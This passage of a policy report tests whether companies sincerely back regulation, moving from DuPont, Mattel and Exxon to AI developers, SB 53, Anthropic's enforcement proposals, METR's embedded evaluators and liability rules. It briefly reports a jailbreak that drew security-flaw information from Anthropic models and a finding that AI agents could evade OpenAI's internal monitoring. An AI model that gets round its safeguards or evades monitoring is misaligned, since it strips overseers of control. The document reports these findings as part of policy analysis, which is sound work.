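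A treaty also appealed to DuPont because the likely alternative was domestic rules that would bind only American producers. In the 1970s the United States had restricted CFCs in aerosols while European governments had not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would bind European producers as well, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that they would not gain an advantage from it.

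An outsider in 1986 could have seen from trade statistics that real prices were flat, and could have heard officials at the Environmental Protection Agency call for an 85% cut. The profits from substitutes were harder to estimate, although European producers guessed at them and suspected that DuPont had changed sides because of a technical breakthrough. The outsider would have concluded that DuPont had good self-interested reasons to support a treaty.

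DuPont's executives gave a different account. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont decided to abandon CFCs. One executive testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. DuPont had kept its pledge, at least by its own judgment of when the evidence became credible. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it had in effect made the decision in 1986, when it turned to substitutes. They also say its vice-president for external affairs pressed for a quick announcement so that DuPont would get most of the credit.

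The change was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. These setbacks don't prove that DuPont was sincere, because it hadn't expected them when it chose its position.

DuPont's self-interest did not make the treaty a bad one. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that regulators look for more industries in which some producers would gain from environmental rules, and enlist those producers as allies. A legislator with a good bill and too few votes may find it more useful to know which companies would gain from the bill than whether their support is sincere.

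### Mattel and the toy-safety law

Several dozen companies recalled toys in 2007, many because of lead. Six of the recalls, covering more than 2 million toys, came from Mattel, the largest American toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price. That September the toy industry's trade association announced that it supported a federal requirement for safety testing, as Consumer Reports noted in comments to Congress. When the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act became law in August 2008, the association's president praised it in *Federal Law a Tribute to Participatory Government* (Keithley, 2008).

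The law required makers of products for children aged 12 and under to have them tested by an outside laboratory. But it allowed a company to use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that the laboratory was "firewalled" against pressure from its owner and would protect consumers at least as well as an outside one. In August 2009 the commission approved seven Mattel laboratories in Mexico, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and California. According to Claims Journal (2009), Mattel had pushed hard for the firewall clause while Congress was writing the law, and the commission issued no press release about its vote.

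Testing costs ran from several hundred dollars to many thousands, depending on the toy and the test. At $1,000 per design, a workshop that makes 500 copies of a wooden train pays $2 each, while a company that makes 500,000 pays a fifth of a cent. The requirement would have favoured Mattel even without the clause. The clause added to that advantage because only a company that owned laboratories, or could afford to build them, could use it. Reason's *Plastic Politics* complained that a law prompted partly by Mattel's failures had left its competitors worse off. The magazine also wrote that Mattel had spent $1 million lobbying for the clause. Claims Journal gives a similar figure for all of Mattel's lobbying in 2008, so Mattel probably spent less on the clause alone.

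Mattel had a reasonable defence. Its spokeswoman said that testers working close to the production lines could check more toys than any other toy company did, and neither Mattel nor Fisher-Price had recalled a toy for lead since 2007. *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009) also records that the commission's staff turned down two of the types of testing Mattel had applied for, though the staff's memorandum suggests that such refusals were sometimes over paperwork rather than independence.

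A reporter in the summer of 2008 could not have known that the commission would approve Mattel's laboratories. But the clause was in the text, and the reporter could have found out by telephone which toy companies had their own laboratories. Without this law, a company as damaged by recalls as Mattel would probably have faced a different law rather than escaped testing. On these facts, any support from Mattel for mandatory testing was what one would expect of a self-serving firm. The case also shows why an observer should ask what amendments a company wanted, because a company can accept a whole rule and profit from one clause.

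### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

In January 2009 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of the oil company ExxonMobil, endorsed a tax on carbon emissions. Barack Obama was about to take office with a rival plan, cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits within the limit. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an investigation by Greenpeace's journalism unit, describes ExxonMobil's support for a tax as part of its strategy against cap and trade. In 2013, after the cap-and-trade bill had failed, Tillerson said he would not support introducing a carbon tax at that time, which fits that description.

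The company later returned to the idea because, it said, a tax offset by cuts in other taxes was far preferable to a patchwork of state, federal and international rules (quoted in the Tax Policy Center's *Exxon, Yes Exxon, Backs a Carbon Tax*). In 2018 it pledged $500,000 a year for two years to Americans for Carbon Dividends, a group campaigning for a carbon tax whose proceeds would go back to the public (Laursen 2018, *ExxonMobil Is Giving $1 Million to Conservative Carbon Tax Campaigners*).

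Anyone following the steps in 2018 would have found two problems. The plan this money supported would also have ended federal and state liability for emitters, according to Planetizen's *ExxonMobil's $1 Million Gift to Fight Climate Change Through Carbon Pricing* (2018). That protection could have been worth far more than a million dollars to an oil company facing lawsuits over climate change. The tax also had little chance of passing. That year the House of Representatives voted 229 to 180 for a resolution calling a carbon tax harmful to the economy.

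*ExxonMobil's Support for a Carbon Tax is a Sham*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, added that 78% of the House members who had received Exxon campaign money since 2013 voted for the resolution. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost every Republican voted for it, and a company could give mostly to Republicans for many other reasons. The group also complained that Exxon's top executives had shown no interest in meeting to discuss an actual carbon-fee proposal in the Senate. This is stronger evidence, because a company that wanted the tax would presumably have wanted to talk to the people trying to pass it.

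In May 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist, told an undercover Unearthed reporter posing as a recruiter that a carbon tax was "not going to happen" and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. The recording caused a scandal when Britain's Channel 4 broadcast it, as Volcovici (2021) reported in *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*. Exxon replied that it was firmly committed to carbon pricing and that McCoy had no part in developing its policy positions. That may be true, and McCoy attributed the remark to "the cynical side of me".

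The undercover reporter's recording should have changed few minds. By 2018 at the latest, anyone could see that Exxon was backing a tax that was unlikely to pass, in a package that would have rid it of lawsuits. Its support therefore cost it almost nothing. This didn't prove that Exxon was lying, since sincere people also back hopeless bills.

### Who falls under California's SB 53

The same procedure works for California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it three weeks later, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, the law sorts companies by two thresholds, one for the computing power used to train a model and one for the combined yearly revenue of the developer and its affiliates.

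| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has not trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None |
| Has trained or begun to train one, with revenue of $500 million or less in the previous year | Publish a basic report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and respect protections for whistleblowers |
| Has trained or begun to train one, with revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus: publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

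Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, if the chips run at 40% of their rated speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model falls far below the threshold. Companies rarely publish their training figures, but when the law took effect, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were the companies most likely to face the heaviest duties.

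The leading companies were already doing most of what these duties required. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already published safety frameworks and reports on new models, and the European Union's AI Act imposed overlapping requirements at a lower computing threshold. The law therefore added little to the burden on Anthropic or its main competitors. The bill's passage was in some doubt because Newsom had vetoed a stricter one, SB 1047, a year earlier, so Anthropic's endorsement may have helped.

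A self-serving company in Anthropic's position could easily have endorsed SB 53 just for the goodwill, so the endorsement is weak evidence of sincerity. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to hurt competitors, because the law had so little effect on them. OpenAI and Meta deserve even less credit, because they welcomed the law after Newsom had signed it, when their support could no longer affect whether it passed.

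### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. The following month Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude for espionage. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent advocate of open models, responded that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to frighten the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

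SB 53 alone is poor support for this charge, but critics can make a better case from what such laws lead to. Once a state has a legal category for dangerous models, it can add duties to it every year, and other states can add their own versions. Complying with each version takes lawyers and specialists in testing models, whom the biggest developers already employ. Officials will also need technical advice, and the companies they regulate have the most to offer. Dickinson explains that this should favour big technology companies because the benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few well-organised firms, while the costs are spread thinly over everybody else. This argument doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to be lying about the dangers of AI. Like the Baptists in Yandle's account, they could be sincere and still help the bootleggers, who profit from the rule.

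Anthropic's later proposals strengthened the critics' case. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and said the release of models that fell short should be "blocked or reversed". Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. Anthropic keeps the weights of its models, the numbers that training produces, on servers it controls, so it can withdraw a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot get them back. If a law required that every release be reversible, Anthropic could comply but its open-weight competitors could not, however safe their models were.

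### How far the thresholds answer it

Defenders of laws like SB 53 reply that the thresholds exempt small rivals, the companies a capture strategy ought to target. They can also argue that if fixed costs favour the largest firms, Anthropic was asking for a law that favoured Google. Google and Meta are much bigger than Anthropic and earn most of their money from advertising. If compliance cost every large developer $5 million a year, to use an invented figure, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.005% for one that earns $100 billion.

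Fixed costs do little to weaken rivals already in the market. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the dominant firm gains when its rivals' marginal costs rise, but a safety framework costs the same to write whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion. This fixed cost would help incumbents mainly if it kept a newcomer out altogether, and $5 million would hardly deter a company that had just spent $140 million on a training run.

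The reply is weaker for companies that don't exist yet. Ball warned that a threshold fixed today will soon cover smaller firms. If computing became 30% cheaper every year, the $140 million training run would cost about $24 million after five years, and many more companies could afford one. The revenue threshold greatly reduces this problem, because a newcomer with modest sales would have only the lighter duties. Even a rich rival such as Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $32 billion in 2025 when it had no product on sale, would have had only those duties if it had trained a frontier model. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but legislators may ignore its advice or lower the thresholds. The exemption will therefore last only as long as it has support, so an aide could usefully ask Anthropic and other backers of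 such laws whether they would oppose a bill that removed it.

SB 53 has little effect on open-weight developers for now. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, a little over a third of the law's threshold. A company that adapts another developer's open model is not covered unless its own training exceeds the threshold. The law doesn't require developers to be able to recall a model, and open-weight developers can publish a framework and a report as easily as anyone else. Reporting incidents is harder for open-weight developers because they cannot see what people do with their copies of the model.

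The charge is much stronger against a power to reverse releases. But the burden on open-weight developers might be justified, because nobody could withdraw a published model that turned out to be dangerous. An estimate of who gains can't settle whether a rule burdens a company's rivals because they are rivals or because their products carry more risk, but the rule's wording can help. A law that let developers publish the weights of any model that passed the same tests as a closed one would be hard to explain as an attack on open models. A ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain size, whatever the test results, would deserve more suspicion, especially if the law didn't require closed developers to protect their own weights from theft.

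Amodei's proposal, like Exxon's support for a carbon tax, was unlikely to cost his company anything soon. Axios reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Unlike Exxon, Anthropic published its own framework and, by Axios's account, was not asking for protection from lawsuits in return. But an observer who gave Exxon little credit for backing a tax that Congress was not going to pass should give Anthropic little credit too. Anthropic's support for blocking power would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if the company repeated it for a specific bill that was close to passing and would put its own next model at risk.

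## Second test: accepting enforcement the firm does not control

Many safety rules leave a company to judge whether it has obeyed them. Under SB 53, for instance, each large developer writes its own safety framework and has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as following it. A self-serving firm can tolerate such rules, but it has more to fear from an outsider who can inspect it, find violations and act on them.

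Suppose, with amounts again in millions of dollars, that a safety duty costs 500 to meet fully and 50 to meet only on paper. A company caught meeting it only on paper loses 1,000 in fines and delayed products. If q is the chance of getting caught, meeting the duty only on paper costs 50 + 1,000q on average, which is less than 500 whenever q is below 0.45. If only the company's own staff check, q might be 0.02, and the duty costs a self-serving firm 70 on average. If a capable outsider checks, q might be 0.6, and the firm does better to comply fully. With the other figures from the original example unchanged, the self-serving firm gains 13 by endorsing the self-policed rule and loses 30 by endorsing the enforced one.

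Sincere firms also have reasons to worry about outside inspectors, who may make mistakes, leak trade secrets or take orders from a politician with a grudge. If a firm that complied fully still faced a 30% chance of a mistaken penalty of 1,000, the rule would cost it 800 rather than 500, and the sincere firm's payoff from endorsing it would fall from 30 to zero. So a company's refusal to accept an arbitrary enforcer is weak evidence that it is insincere.

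### Seven questions about an enforcer

When a company says that it welcomes outside scrutiny, an aide can ask:

1. **Who picks the assessor?** A company that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. It also matters who can dismiss the assessor.
2. **Who pays?** An assessor that depends on one client's fees has a reason to please that client.
3. **What access does the assessor get?** Testing a finished product reveals much less than seeing unreleased models, internal documents and staff.
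4. **Who sees the findings?** Managers can ignore a report that nobody else reads. If the company can cut passages before publication, the aide should find out which ones.
5. **Who can stop a release?** An assessor may have this power, or a regulator, or nobody outside the company.
6. **On what standard of proof?** A regulator that must prove a catastrophe is likely will rarely act, and one that needs no proof can act on a whim.
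7. **What is the penalty?** A fine of $1 million is trivial to a company with billions in revenue.

A weak answer to one question can undo strong answers to several others. For example, giving an assessor full access is of little use if the company can dismiss the assessor after the first bad report.

### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

The June proposals are unusually specific about enforcement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei modeled them on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks, subject to protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary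 decisions". He described the proposals as first steps "to signal our seriousness".

The Advanced AI Framework that accompanied the essay (Anthropic, 2026) would apply the duties to a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich start-up with nothing on sale, which SB 53 largely exempts.

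| Question | Answer in Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor? | The developer, although agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random |
| Who pays? | Not settled; government money and a common industry fund are both options |
| What access? | The unredacted risk report, the most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions |
| Who sees the findings? | The public, except for confidential information; the evaluator can also criticise the developer's redactions |
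| Who can stop a release? | A government agency, either directly or only through a court |
| On what standard? | The developer or evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite safeguards, or the evaluation was missing or inadequate |
| What penalty? | Fines for inadequately safeguarded models, a ban on new releases until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |

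OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment, but the government could under Anthropic's. It also found that most of what OpenAI's proposal needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. A self-serving developer would be more comfortable with OpenAI's version, so Anthropic's proposal is better evidence of sincerity on this question.

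But Anthropic offers several options for the blocking power, and some combinations would be weak. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk if the developer had hired a qualified evaluator, given it enough time and access, and published everything required. The agency could then block the model only if the developer or that evaluator had reported a significant risk. The FAA, by contrast, can ground an aircraft on its own judgment. Anthropic recognises that developers may shop for lenient evaluators and suggests assigning evaluators at random, but that is also optional. A legislator who adopted the limit on the agency without random assignment would leave developers with a good deal of control over their own enforcement.

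Anthropic also declined to ask for broad preemption of state laws, which a self-serving firm would have liked. It wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and to preempt them only narrowly even then. Amodei repeated this in November, writing that a federal bill should mainly be a floor that states are free to build on. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and strongly agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The position will be much better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic keeps to it during negotiations over a real bill, when preemption would be worth a lot of money.

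### When the government blocked Anthropic's models

Days after Amodei's essay appeared, the government stopped an Anthropic release, using existing powers rather than the kind of law he wanted. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic shut down access to its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the Trump administration had placed them under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt, reported that the order covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

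The reason was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had used one to get information about a handful of security flaws, and Amazon alerted the government. Anthropic objected that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Masnick, who thinks Anthropic had been asking for a "regulatory moat", told Amodei to be careful what he asked for.

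To a critic, Anthropic's support for letting officials block models seems to have ended when they blocked its own. A company that supports this power has to expect that officials will sometimes use it on that company's models, and nearly every company believes that its own product is the wrong one to stop. Anthropic replied that the danger was small, although it had written only days earlier that "self-assessment is not enough".

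Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had published its conditions before the order, which is when Hacker and Pierson would look for its real preferences. The framework offered court enforcement, expedited judicial review and equal treatment of equally capable models as protections. In June, by Masnick's account, the company got no due process. The evidence came from an investor that also sells AI models, and if Anthropic was right about the other public models, the government had treated similar products differently. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military's use of its models, so the fear of political favouritism was reasonable. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier AI, made a similar complaint in August, writing that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

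Anthropic's objection barely helps to tell whether the company was sincere or self-serving, because almost any company would have objected, though the defenders are right that it was consistent with what Anthropic had proposed. If 95% of self-serving firms and 80% of sincere ones would have objected, an aide who had put the probability of sincerity at 25% should lower it to about 22%. Accepting the order without complaint would have been more surprising and more informative, though it might only have shown that the company was afraid of the administration.

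The episode changed how strong later support for a law is as evidence of sincerity. Anthropic now knew from experience what a block involves, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called for legislation with compulsory testing and auditing, so Amodei's support for binding rules had survived. However, the alternative to a law had also changed. While officials can stop a release without having to explain why, a statute with fixed criteria and a right of appeal might leave Anthropic freer than having no statute would. A self-serving company in that position could sincerely prefer the statute to the status quo, so a call for a blocking law after June is weaker evidence of sincere support than it first appears. An aide could ask whether Anthropic would support a law that added independent testing and left the government's existing powers as they are.

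### Evaluators inside the company

A company can also let outsiders check its conduct before a law requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but a favourable response is little evidence of sincere support until evaluators arrive. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, particularly under a plan from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

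The main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Dmytro Syzov (2026), who gives the fullest account of the terms for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that the access is roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

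METR's first results from this kind of access came out on November 5. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, began work on August 12, a month before Amodei's announcement, and held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

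Readers had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. A company would give that reason whether it was worried about a dangerous race or protecting its lead. The categories for redaction may be narrow in general, but an assessment of how quickly a company's research is advancing will consist largely of what the company most wants to keep secret. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so the public at least knows how much is missing.

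The access also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. Its public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

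Gyges (2026) makes the strongest case against the arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks, but those supervisors get their authority from the law, and the banks can't remove them.

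Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced the terms. The promise not to veto publication addresses part of the criticism, and METR's record addresses more of it. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the corresponding section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey Anthropic relied on was too small and poorly framed. A self-serving company would have been tempted to look for a gentler reviewer, but Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, and METR criticised it again. Giving METR more access after its criticism is the arrangement's best evidence of sincerity, and unlike the June framework, it had already begun to disadvantage Anthropic.

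Anthropic still faced limited consequences, because METR cannot delay a model and nobody fines Anthropic if METR finds fault. The last three questions on the checklist therefore have no good answer. Anthropic may even have welcomed some of the publicity, since a company preparing to sell shares has little to lose from an outside finding that its products are improving twice as fast as before. The result to watch for is one that investors or customers would rather not hear.

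Anthropic's arrangement with its other large evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is weaker on payment than its arrangement with METR, which took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That is a large instalment cost in Quek's sense, but an expectation is easier to abandon than a contract. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits if the public trusts the technology. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among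 other things, and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

Other developers have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none had the right to approve the industry-wide report. METR also lists Amazon, but not Musk's xAI, among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. OpenAI later let two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The researchers reported in October that agents could avoid the monitoring in several ways. OpenAI deserves the same kind of credit for this as Anthropic does for the November reviews, although a three-week test of one system exposes a company less than having a team on site.

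### A bill that would make evaluation compulsory

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies. The disagreement is informative because Google and OpenAI have both voluntarily let METR examine them, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it likes but could not end one required by law.

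The proposed interval is shorter than anything Anthropic asked for in June, when it suggested a risk report every six months and regular reviews by an evaluator. Backing the bill therefore means accepting more than Anthropic's own framework required. This would be stronger evidence if Anthropic were starting from nothing, but it already has evaluators in its offices and would have less to add than a competitor that had none. The same problem arose with the firm that had already built a safety laboratory for its customers.

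A company could also oppose the bill without opposing outside scrutiny. METR's assessment of a single question at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a requirement of three assessments a year would allow about seventeen weeks for each. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist, so several large developers with that requirement might not find enough qualified people. An aide who hears this objection can ask whether the company would accept the same duty once a year. If it would, its complaint is probably about the timetable, but the timetable was not the problem if the company then objects to any evaluator it cannot dismiss.

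Backing the bill may also be less risky than it looks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

### Signing the European code of practice

In Europe the law already provides an enforcer. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. It includes a commitment to use independent outside evaluators, whom the developer chooses and pays, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

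Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Anthropic said the code reflected principles of transparency and safety the company had long supported. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

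These decisions are weaker evidence of the companies' sincerity than they seem. The duties come from the Act, which binds Meta as much as Anthropic, and a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Signing could therefore be the easier course even for a company that cared nothing about safety, because it offers a recognised route to compliance and fewer questions from officials. The Commission also could not fine these developers for the first year.

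Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the kind of blocking power Amodei called for, and it is already in force across a large market. These powers apply whether or not a company signed the code, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing may reduce the penalty. But a company that has accepted the code's account of what the Act requires will find it harder to argue to the Commission that the Act requires less.

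Meta's refusal is hard to interpret for the same reason. Meta gave up an easier relationship with the regulator, which suggests that it objected to something in the code, but that could have been the copyright chapter, the paperwork or outside scrutiny of its models. xAI's choice is a little more informative, because it accepted the only chapter that provides for independent evaluation and turned down the two that have more to do with its training data and documentation.

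## Third test: accepting liability for harm

Regulators' fines normally go to the government, but people injured by a company can also sue it for compensation. The more harm a company expects to cause, the more compensation it expects to pay. Accepting liability should therefore distinguish companies that expect to cause little harm from those that expect to cause more, even if no official inspects them.

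Suppose two AI developers each risk an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The careful one has a 0.01% chance of causing it in any year, and the careless one has a 0.1% chance. If each must pay for the damage it causes, the careful developer expects to pay $10 million a year and the careless one $100 million. If agreeing to this liability would win a developer $50 million a year in extra business, only the careful one would agree.

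But a careful company that wants only profit may also welcome liability, because liability costs careless rivals ten times as much. Support for liability is therefore better evidence that a company believes its own safety claims than that it would accept a loss for the public good. If a company tells customers that its models are safe but tells legislators that it cannot afford to pay for accidents, an aide should ask it to explain the discrepancy. A company that warns of catastrophe and still accepts liability has taken a more expensive position, since by its own account it may have to pay.

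### Four kinds of liability rule

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A cap limits the total. A safe harbour shields a company that has met stated requirements. The two developers would expect to pay very different amounts under these rules:

| Rule | Careful developer, per year | Careless developer, per year |
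|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $100 million |
| Negligence, if courts judge care correctly | Nothing | $100 million |
| Strict liability with a cap of $10 billion | $1 million | $10 million |
| Safe harbour for anyone who publishes a safety plan | Nothing | Nothing |

Now suppose that being careful costs an extra $50 million a year. The careful developer still pays less in total than the careless one under strict liability ($60 million against $100 million) and under negligence ($50 million against $100 million). But it pays more under the cap ($51 million against $10 million) and under the safe harbour ($50 million against nothing).

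Accepting strict liability reveals the most about a company's sincerity, because even a company that does everything right expects to pay something. Accepting liability for negligence is more like a tied-hands signal, which costs a company little if it intends to be careful and trusts the courts to recognise that it was. A safe harbour works like a negligence rule with a clearer standard if only careful companies can meet its requirements. But if any company can qualify by publishing a document, asking for the safe harbour amounts to asking for protection from liability without having to be careful.

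### A company can lose only what it has

All these figures assume that the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when it can't. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, which could cause losses in the billions. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety, because it can't lose more than $100 million.

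If H is the harm, p its yearly probability and A the company's assets, the company expects to pay

p × min(H, A)

If a developer with $1 trillion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $2 trillion, the expected harm is $2 billion a year. The developer expects to pay only $1 billion of that, because it can't pay more than its assets. It would refuse to spend $1.5 billion a year on a precaution that removed the risk, although the precaution would be worth the money to society. A developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to pay $50 million a year, a fortieth of the expected harm.

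Even these figures are probably too high for a real company. Much of a technology company's market value comes from expected future profits, which would shrink if the company caused a catastrophe. A developer worth $1 trillion on the stock market therefore could not pay victims $1 trillion.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose, in millions of dollars, that spending 20 on safety cuts the chance of a loss of 1,000 from 10% to 2%. Under strict liability, a company with assets A pays 20 + 0.02A on average if it is careful and 0.1A if it isn't, so it takes care only if A is above 250. Under negligence, a careful company pays only the 20 for safety and owes no damages, so it takes care if A is above 200. A company with assets of 225 would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability. A developer may have a legitimate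 reason to prefer negligence, although the advantage depends on courts being able to determine what reasonable care was.

Accepting unlimited liability for a catastrophe is therefore a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, especially for companies with little to lose. For the $2 trillion catastrophe, a start-up with $1 billion expects to pay $1 million a year, a thousandth of what the trillion-dollar developer expects to pay. A poor company might even back strict liability because it would cost rich competitors more. Google and Meta could lose their advertising businesses in such a lawsuit, while Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business of that size to lose, so the same statement in favour of liability would probably cost Google more than it would cost Anthropic.

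### Insurance and bonds

Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring companies to carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000. Insurance also increases the reward for being careful, since cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point takes $500 off the premium, compared with a saving of $100 without insurance.

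The trillion-dollar developer would pay $1 billion a year to insure the second trillion at a fair price. Added to the $1 billion it already expected to lose, this would bring its cost to the full $2 billion of expected harm. Nobody sells such a policy, so a real insurance requirement would have to be much smaller.

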